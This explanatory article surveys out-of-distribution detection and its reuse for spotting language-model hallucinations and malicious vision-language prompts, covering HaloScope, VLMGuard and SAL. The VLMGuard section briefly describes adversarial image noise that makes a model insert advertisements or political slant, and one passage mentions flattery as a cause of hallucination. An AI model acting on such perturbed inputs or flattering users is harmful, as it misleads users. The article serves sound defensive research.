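# Detecting hallucinations in language models and malicious prompts in vision-language models as out-of-distribution detection

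## Out-of-distribution detection, hallucinations and malicious prompts

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same probability distribution as a machine-learning model's training data. Researchers developed detection methods mostly for image classifiers, which have no built-in way to decline an input. More recently, some researchers have applied these methods to detecting false answers from language models and malicious requests to models that take images together with text.

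### A classifier with no way to decline

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, including frogs, ships and trucks. A network trained on it computes ten numbers called logits for each picture, one per class. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. The probabilities therefore add up to 1 even for a picture that belongs to none of the ten classes, such as a photograph of a house number, and often one class gets nearly all of the probability. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) report that their CIFAR-10 network gave its top class a probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 for a picture from a set of house numbers.

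The same thing happens where mistakes do more harm. The doctoral dissertation *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) shows an object detector trained on driving scenes confidently labeling a helicopter as one of the classes it was trained on. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, since it rewards accuracy on those classes and never penalizes confidence on anything else.

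The usual remedy is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that computes a score for each input. If the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, the system withholds the classifier's answer or passes the input to a person. Engineers can set the threshold without any abnormal examples by choosing the value at which, say, 95% of normal pictures pass.

In Du's formulation, an input to an image classifier is out-of-distribution if it belongs to a class outside the label set, and the classifier should make no prediction for it. Related fields use slightly different definitions, but the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) groups out-of-distribution detection with anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection because all five define an in-distribution and look for whatever falls outside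 it. Answers and prompts do not come with a list of classes, so a method for language has to specify which distribution it treats as normal.

### Three classic scores

The oldest standard score is the top softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging inputs for which it is low, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the field's name. They knew that this probability is a poor measure of confidence, since a handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But real digits tended to score higher still, so the ranking was useful even though the number alone was misleading.

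Liu and colleagues compute their energy score from the logits. For logits f₁ to f_K, and leaving out an optional scaling constant, the energy is E(x) = −log(exp f₁ + … + exp f_K), and a high energy marks an input as suspicious. Energy keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. For example, logits of 2, 0 and 0 give the same top probability as logits of 10, 8 and 8, 0.79, but their energies are −2.24 and −10.24. For the CIFAR-10 picture and the house number above, the energies were −11.19 and −7.11, a much wider gap than between their top softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99.

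The Mahalanobis score uses a network's features, the vector of numbers it computes just before the output. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. They then measure the squared distance from an input's features f(x) to the nearest class average, (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c). The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data vary little. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, this distance detected 54.5% of house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the softmax score. Slightly perturbing each input and combining distances from several layers raised the detection rate to 96.4%.

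None of the three methods is best in every case. Du compares them on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, against five collections of foreign pictures, again with 95% of normal pictures passing. On average, the softmax score missed 80% of the foreign pictures, energy missed 72% and the Mahalanobis distance missed 60%. The Mahalanobis detector missed 21% of the pictures in a resized version of one scene collection but 91% in a cropped version of the same collection, so a detector's performance on one kind of abnormal input is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

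### Tokens, layers and representations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector for every token, called the token's hidden representation, from the vectors of the layer below. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), a paper on detecting hallucinations, gives the final step as softmax(w·f_L(x) + b), where f_L(x) is the representation of token x at the last layer L, and w and b are weights learned in training. This is the same softmax as in the image classifier, with the vocabulary in place of the ten classes.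 The probabilities of the possible next tokens also add up to 1, whether or not the training data contained the fact in question.

In models of this type, a token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's representation can therefore draw on the whole text, which makes it convenient for a detector. Du and colleagues put the question before the model's answer and take the final token's vector at a chosen layer. This vector has the same length however long the answer is, so it can serve as f(x) in the Mahalanobis score. Someone with access only to a model's text output cannot read these vectors, so the HaloScope experiments used LLaMA-2 and OPT, two model families with open internals.

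A vision-language model, or VLM, accepts images as well as text. In LLaVA, a widely studied open VLM, an image encoder converts patches of the image into vectors called visual tokens, which are the same size as the vectors for text tokens. The model processes the visual and text tokens in one sequence, so a representation at the end of the prompt can reflect both the image and the words. It then generates its answer token by token, as before.

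### False answers

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to also cover statements that the source material does not support, some of which are true. Detecting false answers is a different task from detecting unsupported ones, so an experiment needs an explicit rule for which answers count as hallucinations.

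Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by relating them to a classification problem. A language model can be used to classify plausible statements as valid or erroneous, by calling a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least twice this classifier's error rate on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors, minus two correction terms. The first is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, which is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second measures how badly calibrated the model is, and they argue that it is small after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from a large body of text.

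Birthdays follow no pattern, so a classifier that separates true statements from false ones must do badly on birthdays missing from the training data, and the language model must then make errors too. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that data, we should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after pretraining. Later training could teach it to abstain, but most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing scores better than abstaining.

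The theorem concerns a sorter built from output probabilities, so it does not establish how much a detector could learn from hidden representations. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found signals about factual accuracy in a model's internal activations, and HaloScope depends on such signals.

### Malicious prompts

A malicious prompt is an input meant to make a model produce harmful or disallowed output. The attack can be in the text, the picture or both. *VLMGuard* (Du, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) includes experiments on a mild kind of attack, in which the attacker adds computed noise to an ordinary photograph, adjusting the pixels step by step until the model's answers about the picture take on some unwanted feature. When asked what the photograph shows, the model might correctly answer that it is a cassette player and then add an advertisement for a website. Other pictures in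 the set make the model answer in a different language or with a political slant.

The first version of *VLMGuard* defined malicious prompts as those that lead the model to generate malicious text. Taken literally, this means an attack would not count as malicious if the model refused it. The revised version (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the intent behind the prompt, so a detector can judge a prompt before the model generates anything. However, intent is harder to observe than output, and in practice whoever built the benchmark assigns the label.

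### Measuring a detector

Experiments on all of these tasks often use the same three measures. Suppose a detector gives each answer a suspicion score, where a higher score means the answer is more likely to be false. The six answers below have made-up scores. The answer that gets the capital of Saudi Arabia wrong comes from Alansari and Luqman.

| Answer | Correct? | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
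| The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah | No | 0.9 |
| The capital of Canada is Toronto | No | 0.7 |
| The capital of Kazakhstan is Astana | Yes | 0.6 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | No | 0.4 |
| The capital of Japan is Tokyo | Yes | 0.3 |
| The capital of France is Paris | Yes | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the top three answers. The true-positive rate is the share of abnormal examples that it flags, which here is two of the three false answers, or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal examples that it wrongly flags, which here is one of the three correct answers, or 33%. Moving the threshold can change both rates. At 0.35, the detector also flags Sydney, which raises the true-positive rate to 100%, while the false-positive rate stays at 33%. At 0.65, it no longer flags Astana, so the false-positive rate falls to 0%, but it misses Sydney again.

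The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. There are nine ways to pair a false answer in the table with a correct one. The false answer scores higher in all except one pair, Sydney against Astana, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

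A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are false, and the detector keeps the rates it had at the threshold of 0.5. It would flag about 7 false answers and 330 correct ones, so only about one alarm in fifty would be right. The AUROC would be unchanged, because it doesn't depend on how common each kind of answer is. For that reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report precision, the share of flagged examples that were correctly flagged.

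Some of the original papers reverse these terms. Work on images usually calls the normal examples positive, and HaloScope likewise treats truthful answers as the positive class. Swapping the labels and reversing the sign of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the true-positive and false-positive rates change meaning. The common image measure "FPR95" is the share of abnormal pictures that pass as normal when 95% of normal ones pass. With abnormal examples as the positives, the softmax score's FPR95 of 80% on CIFAR-100 becomes a true-positive rate of 20% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

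### From pictures to answers and prompts

HaloScope and VLMGuard grew out of work on images in the group of Yixuan Li, who also publishes as Sharon Li, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Li co-developed the energy score and later supervised Xuefeng Du's doctorate. Du's early papers addressed the shortage of abnormal training examples by generating artificial ones. VOS, a 2022 method, models the features of each known class as a Gaussian distribution and samples artificial outliers from its low-probability regions.

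In his later image work, Du found abnormal examples among the unlabeled inputs that a deployed classifier receives, most of which are normal. He models this mixture as P_wild = (1 − π)P_in + πP_out, a formula from robust statistics in which π, the contamination ratio, is the share of abnormal examples. His method SAL, short for "Separate And Learn", picks out likely outliers from the mixture and then trains a classifier to tell them from labeled normal pictures. On the CIFAR-100 comparison above, with a π of 0.1, SAL mistook only 1.9% of foreign pictures for normal ones on average.

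That number should be compared cautiously with the Mahalanobis score's 60%, because the mixture in the main experiment contained out-of-distribution images from the same collection as those in the test. SAL had therefore already trained on the kind of outlier it had to detect. WOODS, an earlier method that trained on the same mixtures, is the fairer comparison, and it let through 7.8% of the outliers.

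HaloScope, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, applies the two-step plan to language-model answers, treating truthful answers as the normal part of the mixture and hallucinations as the contamination. Whereas SAL uses 25,000 labeled pictures of known classes as a reference point and to set its cutoff, HaloScope starts from the unlabeled answers alone and chooses its settings with a validation set of 100 question-answer pairs. Du's dissertation, which places the image work and HaloScope in one line of research, calls the two closely connected but says that their approaches and problem formulations differ. Hallucination detection examines a model's output rather than its input, which is what out-of-distribution detection examines.

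VLMGuard applied out-of-distribution detection to inputs again. Its first version, released in October 2024 from work Du did while at Microsoft, treated the prompts that users send to a VLM as the unlabeled mixture. Fang and colleagues rebuilt the experiments around other collections of prompts and added a mathematical argument for the score. Their revision appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Du, now at Nanyang Technological University and publishing as Sean Du, was the corresponding author.

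## What counts as out of distribution in an answer or a prompt

No list of classes defines what is normal for an answer or a prompt, so researchers have defined it in four other ways. Some call an input abnormal when it is unlike the model's training data. Others treat truthful answers or harmless prompts as normal, regardless of what the model was trained on. A third group measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and a fourth runs a statistical test that assumes by default that the model answers correctly. The same answer can be normal under one definition and abnormal under another.

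### Inputs unlike the training data

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) give the definition closest to the original one. They studied models that summarize or translate text. Their summarizer was trained on BBC news articles, and a common failure on CNN articles was to output "All images are copyrighted" as the summary.

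They first tried perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens in its output. Perplexity is the closest text equivalent of the top softmax probability, but it did badly. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, its AUROC was 42%, worse than chance, because perplexity tended to be lower on them than on the BBC articles.

Hidden representations worked better. Ren and colleagues average the last-layer vectors of the input tokens to get a single vector z. They fit one Gaussian distribution to the vectors of 10,000 BBC articles and compute z's Mahalanobis distance from its center, MD(z). They then fit a second Gaussian to 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of English web text, and compute the distance MD₀(z) to that. The relative Mahalanobis score is the difference:

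RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

A positive score suggests that the text is closer to general web text than to BBC news. A text that is odd in some irrelevant way will be far from both Gaussians, and the subtraction removes much of that shared distance. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the plain distance had an AUROC of 65% and the relative score 83%. The relative score computed from the generated summary's vectors reached 96%. Both relative scores had AUROCs above 99% on dialogues and Reddit stories, which differ more from news.

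A single Gaussian is a crude model of normal text. *Rainproof* (2022), another paper on text generators, argues that the representations form several clusters, whereas the Mahalanobis distance assumes one. A text generator can't use a separate center for each class, as a classifier can, because its data isn't divided into classes.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the relative score predicts crowd workers' ratings of summary quality. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. Across BBC articles and three foreign collections together, the correlation was 0.385 for the relative score on the summaries, 0.300 for perplexity, and 0.422 for a regression combining perplexity with the relative scores for input and output. Within the BBC articles alone, it fell to 0.053 for the relative score and 0.256 for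 perplexity. The relative score therefore distinguishes well between collections but is almost no help in identifying bad summaries of familiar kinds of articles. This is a serious limitation for hallucination detection, since many false answers are replies to ordinary questions.

In an opposite case from the translation experiments, the input score failed to flag legal texts as out of distribution, with an AUROC of only 39%. But these texts shared much of their vocabulary with the training data and the model translated them well, so letting them through would have done no harm.

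### Truthful answers and harmless prompts as the normal class

HaloScope defines its normal class as truthful answers and VLMGuard defines its normal class as benign prompts, so neither definition depends on similarity to the training data. A familiar-sounding false answer therefore counts as abnormal, and a strange but harmless prompt counts as normal.

The definition does not help anyone find the abnormal examples, so both methods also rely on an empirical assumption about hidden representations. Du and colleagues expect most answers to be truthful and to lie near the average representation, with hallucinated ones farther out. Fang and colleagues similarly argue that when malicious prompts are rare, the benign ones determine the average and the malicious ones deviate from it. Distance from the average is therefore evidence about the label, but it can be misleading even though the definition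 cannot be wrong.

Du and colleagues themselves, in the HaloScope paper as in Du's later dissertation, distinguish their problem formulation from that of out-of-distribution detection.

### Uncertainty about the next token

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) describe the label a classifier gives to a picture of an unknown class as a kind of hallucination. They also treat choosing the next token as classification, and argue that both detection problems are problems of measuring the model's uncertainty. They compute scores from the geometry of the last layer at each token and average them over the answer.

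They name several obstacles to applying image detectors to large language models. Many of these detectors use statistics of the training features, but a language model's training text is often proprietary, and even when it is available, processing all of it takes too much computation. A language model also has hundreds of thousands of possible labels, while an image classifier has thousands at most. Finally, the next token may be drawn at random, so the token in the answer is not always the one the model ranked highest.

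The analogy is also weak because language models have no real counterpart to a missing class. A classifier that has never seen a helicopter has no correct label for one, whereas a language model's vocabulary contains the tokens to spell out almost any correct answer. The model may also give a wrong answer with high confidence. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues define a hallucination as a response outside the set of correct ones, so uncertainty is evidence of a hallucination but not part of its definition.

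### Correct answering as the null hypothesis

A statistical test starts with a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it if the data would be too unusual were it true. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) use the null hypothesis that a prompt is unlikely to make the model hallucinate. They compute several existing uncertainty scores for the prompt and compare them with the scores of prompts that the model answers correctly, using a procedure designed to limit false alarms.

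Their test classifies a prompt put to a particular model, rather than a single answer. In the experiments, they sampled 20 answers per prompt and compared each with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping wording. An answer passed if it scored at least 0.3, and a prompt counted as normal if at least 18 of its 20 answers passed.

They needed a rule like this because a language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, which makes it hard to classify the question as normal or abnormal. Classification is easier in image research, where the normal pictures usually come from one dataset and the abnormal ones from another. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli also avoid hidden representations because the makers of closed models do not expose them.

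Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Ren's score probably would not flag the question, because it is ordinary, but HaloScope's definition puts the answer outside the normal class because it is false. The token-level scores depend on how uncertain the model was when it produced the word "Sydney". If the model answers Canberra in 18 of 20 samples and Sydney in the other two, the statistical test counts the prompt as normal, so even a perfect detector of abnormal prompts would not flag the Sydney answer.

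### Why researchers adopted the framing

The main attraction is that normal examples are much easier to get than abnormal ones. Du and colleagues point out that people must check many answers to build a labeled set of hallucinations, and must keep doing so as models change. Fang and colleagues add that attack methods change too. If malicious prompts are rare, someone looking for them in a system's logs must read many harmless prompts to find each one.

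The abnormal examples also have little in common. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli mention hallucinations caused by missing knowledge, by biased training data and by a tendency to flatter the user, and they doubt that any single score can catch all of them. A detector that describes only normal examples does not need a list of everything that can go wrong. An unlabeled mixture provides more information because it also contains real abnormal examples.

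These are good reasons to want such a detector, but they don't show that false answers or malicious prompts will get abnormal scores. That has to be established separately for each type of score.

### Familiar falsehoods and unusual but harmless prompts

Popular misconceptions are a hard case for detecting false answers. TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around them, asks who first started Tesla Motors, and a tempting wrong answer is Elon Musk, who joined after others had founded the company. Because a common mistake appears in many texts, a model can repeat it fluently and with high probability, so the answer may not look unusual and the model may not be uncertain. Du and colleagues use this question to illustrate HaloScope, which gave higher truthfulness scores to true answers than to false ones. This is some evidence that representations can carry information about truth that the wording does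 not, but an example chosen as an illustration can't show how often this happens.

Whether an answer is true also depends on the world, which changes. The previous section's table marked "The capital of Kazakhstan is Astana" as correct, but between 2019 and 2022 the city's official name was Nur-Sultan. A detector that uses only the text and the vectors of a fixed model would give the sentence the same score in 2020 as today. At best, it can detect what the model learned about the world during training.

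With prompts, the more obvious danger is a false alarm. VLMGuard's subspace score measures how far a representation extends along the directions in which the mixture varies most. Fang and colleagues paraphrased harmless prompts by machine-translating them into another language and back. The paraphrases were still harmless, but their scores were systematically higher and overlapped much more with those of malicious prompts. Fang and colleagues explain that the directions of greatest variation can reflect a prompt's phrasing, length or template as well as malice. Their second-stage classifier, a small network trained on labels derived from the score, separated the paraphrases from the malicious prompts more clearly.

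Fang and colleagues then tested the classifier on harmless but unusual prompts from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. They added 200 MMMU prompts to the unlabeled training mixture and another 200 to the test set. To check that these prompts were unusual, they computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two collections of vectors differ and is zero if both have the same distribution. The MMMU prompts differed more from the ordinary benign prompts (0.9713) than the malicious prompts did (0.7362).

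A detector that flagged whatever was farthest from normal would therefore have flagged the MMMU exam questions first. The trained classifier, however, gave them mostly low scores, well separated from those of the malicious prompts. Distance adds up differences of every kind, including subject matter and layout, while a classifier can learn to give weight to only some of them. In this experiment, the direction in which a prompt differed from the usual ones mattered more than the size of the difference.

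The test is less demanding than it may sound, because the training mixture already contained 200 prompts from the same benchmark. It shows that the classifier can learn to accept an unusual kind of harmless prompt that is present in its training data, but not how it would treat a kind missing from that data. On the other hand, the mixture contained very few malicious prompts. Fang and colleagues remark that a contamination ratio of 0.001 left only one, so the 0.005 they used here implies about five. It is somewhat surprising that the method coped, because the MMMU prompts would have outnumbered the malicious ones by about forty to one, and one might have expected the directions of greatest variation to pick out the MMMU prompts instead.

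Perplexity can also be used to check whether malicious prompts are merely unusual text. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, its AUROC was between 51% and 54% on two of the three mixtures, close to chance. On the third, it was 81% for one model and 85% for another. However, the benign and malicious prompts in that mixture came from separate collections, so perplexity may partly have reflected differences between the collections.

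### What correct examples alone can teach

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical result for a more general form of the problem. It represents a possible world as the set K of all statements that are true in it. A learner has a list of candidate worlds but does not know which is the real one. An adversary shows it true statements one at a time, in any order, and must eventually show them all. The learner can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each step, the learner guesses whether the model's set of outputs, G, contains anything false. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point onward, however late that is.

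Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible for a given list of worlds exactly when a learner could work out, from true statements alone, which world it is in. E. Mark Gold studied this learning problem, called language identification in the limit, in 1967. Dana Angluin later found the exact condition for solving it, which few lists of worlds meet.

The proof works in both directions. A learner that can identify the world can check the model's outputs against it. Conversely, given a working hallucination detector, we can discard every candidate world that lacks a statement we have already seen, then run the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a language model's output. The detector will eventually reject any candidate that contains statements that are false in the real world. The first candidate on the list to survive both checks will eventually be the correct one.

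Identification can fail even in a simple case where the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n only the first n statements are true, in one further world all of them are true, and the model asserts every statement. A learner that has seen statements 1 to 50 cannot know whether statement 51 is false or has just not come up yet. If all statements are true, the learner must eventually settle on the guess that the model does not hallucinate. But it will have seen only finitely many statements by then, and those may be the only true ones. The adversary can repeat them until the learner changes its guess, then reveal new ones until it changes back, and continue forever.

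Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which world i consists of the multiples of i, and mistakenly state that no detector exists for it. The smallest number in world i is i itself, so the learner only has to track the smallest number it has seen. Their proof doesn't depend on the example.

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds if the adversary must show every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The learner checks whether the model produces any statement labeled false, and if the model has a false output, its label will eventually appear. But this learner eventually receives the truth value of every statement, which is far more than any real project could supply. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs and whether noisy labels would be enough.

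Later work sometimes states the negative result too broadly. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes detection from correct examples as provably impossible, but omits that this depends on the collection of candidate worlds. Karbasi and colleagues defend their idealizations by arguing that clean data and unlimited computation make the learner's task easier, so a negative result should carry over to practice. This is fair for those two assumptions, but the theorem also requires the learner to eventually stop making mistakes, and a detector with an AUROC of 80% can be useful even though it still makes many. The learner must also decide whether the model ever produces a falsehood, whereas HaloScope ranks particular answers and can use hidden representations to do so.

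Neither theorem covers an unlabeled mixture, which contains errors but doesn't identify them. HaloScope and VLMGuard also use some labels, about 100 examples each, to choose their settings. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that negative examples need not come from experts. Its learner starts with a hypothesis so broad that nearly everything it allows is false, so random samples from it are very likely to be errors. The learner uses these samples to find a narrower hypothesis, then repeats the process. This result concerns generating text and depends on the first hypothesis being much broader than the truth, so it only indirectly supports detectors that make their own labels.

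### The objection from image classification

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the methods borrowed from image research have a basic flaw even when used on images, because training only on normal classes does not require a classifier to learn what sets other things apart. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs may label an airplane as one of them with high confidence if the airplane shares the features the network uses to tell them apart. Feature-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure whether an input's features are unusual, and logit-based scores measure whether the model's choice of label is uncertain, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

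In their experiments, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave pictures of dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 54%. Uncertainty had the opposite problem on ImageNet, a large photograph collection where many pictures show several objects and could correctly have more than one label. The classifiers' uncertainty was high on these pictures even though they were in distribution, and the AUROC for telling them from out-of-distribution pictures was only about 60%.

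Another result from Li, Lu and colleagues bears directly on subspace methods. They used examples of the foreign pictures to choose the directions in feature space that best revealed such pictures. Using only those directions improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one foreign collection made detection worse on others. Normal data alone therefore isn't enough to determine which directions matter.

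They also tested a language model, BART, trained on the MultiNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal examples, uncertainty scores missed more than 95% of examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, both foreign datasets. The SNLI misses are less serious than they look because SNLI poses the same task as MultiNLI, with the same three labels. If BART answers those examples correctly, there is no error to catch, as with Ren's legal texts.

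One could still defend uncertainty as a signal for hallucination detection, which aims to find false answers and uses an input's origin only as a clue. A classifier's uncertainty may be a poor sign that a picture is out of distribution and still a good sign that the classifier is likely to be wrong. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, perplexity was bad at recognizing out-of-distribution articles but predicted the quality of summaries within the BBC collection better than the distance scores did. Uncertainty does not help detect misconceptions that a model holds confidently, though, or malicious prompts, since a model may be quite sure how to answer a harmful request.

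Li, Lu and colleagues argue that detecting foreign inputs requires estimating how probable an input is among foreign inputs as well as normal ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), so it is not enough to model the normal data and flag whatever has low probability. Ren's relative score partly meets this objection, because subtracting one Gaussian distance from another estimates the logarithm of such a ratio, up to constants. It uses general web text in place of the foreign inputs, so it should work best when the foreign inputs resemble web text more than the training data does.

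Larger models trained on more varied data are another possible remedy, and Li, Lu and colleagues accept that they help. But even with the features of the largest image model they tested, a difficult comparison had more than 5% irreducible error, meaning error that no score computed from those features could remove. Experiments are needed to show whether a language model's representations separate true from false answers any better.

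Li, Lu and colleagues consider the most natural fix to be adding an extra class for "anything else" and training on examples of it. They tried this with a network that had keyboards and porcupines as its normal classes and cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. The network recognized bottles and cans as foreign, since these are similar to the foreign examples it had seen, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. HaloScope and VLMGuard are closer to this fix than to the detectors that Li, Lu and colleagues criticize, because their unlabeled mixture supplies abnormal examples from actual use. The mixture helps only to the extent that future abnormal examples resemble those already in it, so a detector trained on last month's prompts could miss a new style of attack.

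## Finding suspicious examples in unlabeled data

HaloScope and VLMGuard both start by sorting unlabeled examples into a suspicious group and a normal-looking one. They describe the unlabeled data with the same contamination formula as SAL, which comes from the statistician Peter Huber's work on robust estimation:

P_unlabeled = (1 − π)P_normal + πP_abnormal

π is again the share of abnormal examples, so when π is 0.005, a log of 2,000 prompts contains about ten malicious ones.

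Huber wanted to estimate properties of the normal part, such as its average, despite the contamination. HaloScope and VLMGuard are meant to find the contamination itself. The formula alone is not enough for this, because swapping the two distributions and replacing π with 1 − π gives the same mixture. A sorting method therefore also needs information about which part is normal. This can come from a separate sample of examples known to be normal, or from an assumption, such as that abnormal examples are few and lie far from the average.

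SAL and VLMGuard chose π for their experiments by mixing labeled collections and hiding the labels. Their main experiments used 0.1 and 0.005. HaloScope's unlabeled data are a language model's answers to benchmark questions, so π is the share that the model gets wrong. That share may not be small, particularly on a benchmark of popular misconceptions such as TruthfulQA.

### SAL's use of gradients

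SAL has a sample of known normal examples. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use it to train an image classifier and then compare pictures by their gradients. A classifier's loss measures how badly its output fits a label, and the gradient lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The procedure has five steps:

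1. Train the classifier on 25,000 labeled normal pictures and average their gradients at the end of training. This average is the reference gradient.
2. Give each unlabeled picture the label that the classifier predicts for it, compute the gradient for that label and subtract the reference.
3. Find the direction v along which these differences extend farthest in total, measured by the sum of their squared projections. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that holds the differences.
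4. Score each picture by its own squared projection, τ = ⟨gradient − reference, v⟩².
5. Choose a threshold T that 95% of the labeled normal pictures fall below. Unlabeled pictures above T become candidate outliers, which SAL then uses to train a detector.

In practice, SAL uses only the gradients for the network's second-to-last layer, and it keeps a separate reference and direction for each predicted class. Using one direction for all classes worked about equally well.

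Normal pictures should stay near the reference because a trained network has a low loss on them, and a smooth loss has a short gradient when it is close to its minimum of zero. Du and colleagues use this to bound the share of the mixture's normal pictures that the filter wrongly picks out. With enough data, that share is at most about 8β₁R*/T, where R* is the lowest average loss that any network of the chosen kind can reach on normal pictures, and β₁ limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights change.

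A second bound concerns the outliers that the filter misses. Its main term depends on the discrepancy ζ, which measures how far the mixture's average gradient lies from that of normal data. The term disappears if ζ is at least 2.011√(8β₁R*) + 1.011√π. Du and colleagues checked this condition with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and photographs of textures as the outliers. At a π of 0.5, ζ was 2.49, well above the formula's second term of 0.71, and they argue that R* is close enough to zero for the first term to be negligible. Another theorem shows that if the filter makes few errors, the detector trained on its output performs close to the best achievable one.

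These theorems are better read as an explanation of why the filter works than as a prediction of its actual error rates. According to them, the filter works when the classifier fits the normal data well and the outliers pull the average gradient in a consistent direction. The bounds do not predict error rates because they contain additional terms that scale with √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n the number of labeled pictures. Image networks commonly have millions of weights, and SAL had 25,000 labeled pictures, so these terms are not small.

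With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, textures as the outliers and a π of 0.1, the filter wrongly selected 3.7% of the normal pictures and missed 30% of the outliers. In a mixture of 1,000 pictures, it would select about 70 of the 100 outliers along with 33 normal pictures, so about two thirds of the candidates would be real outliers. One likely cause of the misses is the network's overconfidence, which is also the reason detection is needed. If the network is almost certain of its label for an outlier, the loss for that label is close to zero and the gradient is small, so the picture looks normal to the filter.

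The final detector did much better than the filter. Most of its lead over WOODS, an earlier method, came from the Places365 collection, where SAL missed 3.5% and WOODS missed 29.6%. The choice of direction mattered. When Du and colleagues replaced the projection with GradNorm, which scores a gradient by its overall length, the average miss rate rose from 1.9% to 23.8%.

SAL's advantage was smaller when the outliers in the mixture were of a different kind from those in the test. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a large set of random images as the training outliers, SAL missed an average of 7.5% of images from five other collections, compared with 9.6% for WOODS. When the training and test outliers came from the same collection, SAL missed 0.7%, though that detector had also trained for longer.

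### What changed for language models

SAL uses the gradient of the loss for a predicted class. Answers and prompts have no predicted class, so HaloScope and VLMGuard use a hidden representation instead. The model already computes this representation when it processes the text, so using it avoids the extra computation that gradients require.

In SAL, normal examples should cluster because training an image classifier pushes their gradients toward zero. This reason no longer applies after the replacement, since nothing in a language model's training pushes the representations of truthful answers toward their average. Those representations may well be scattered by topic, length or wording.

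HaloScope and VLMGuard also don't use the labeled normal set. One of its two uses in SAL was to supply the reference point, and both methods use the average of the whole mixture instead. This average includes the abnormal examples, so it lies a fraction π of the way from the normal average to the abnormal one. The shift hardly matters when π is 0.005, but when π is 0.5 the reference point is halfway between the two averages.

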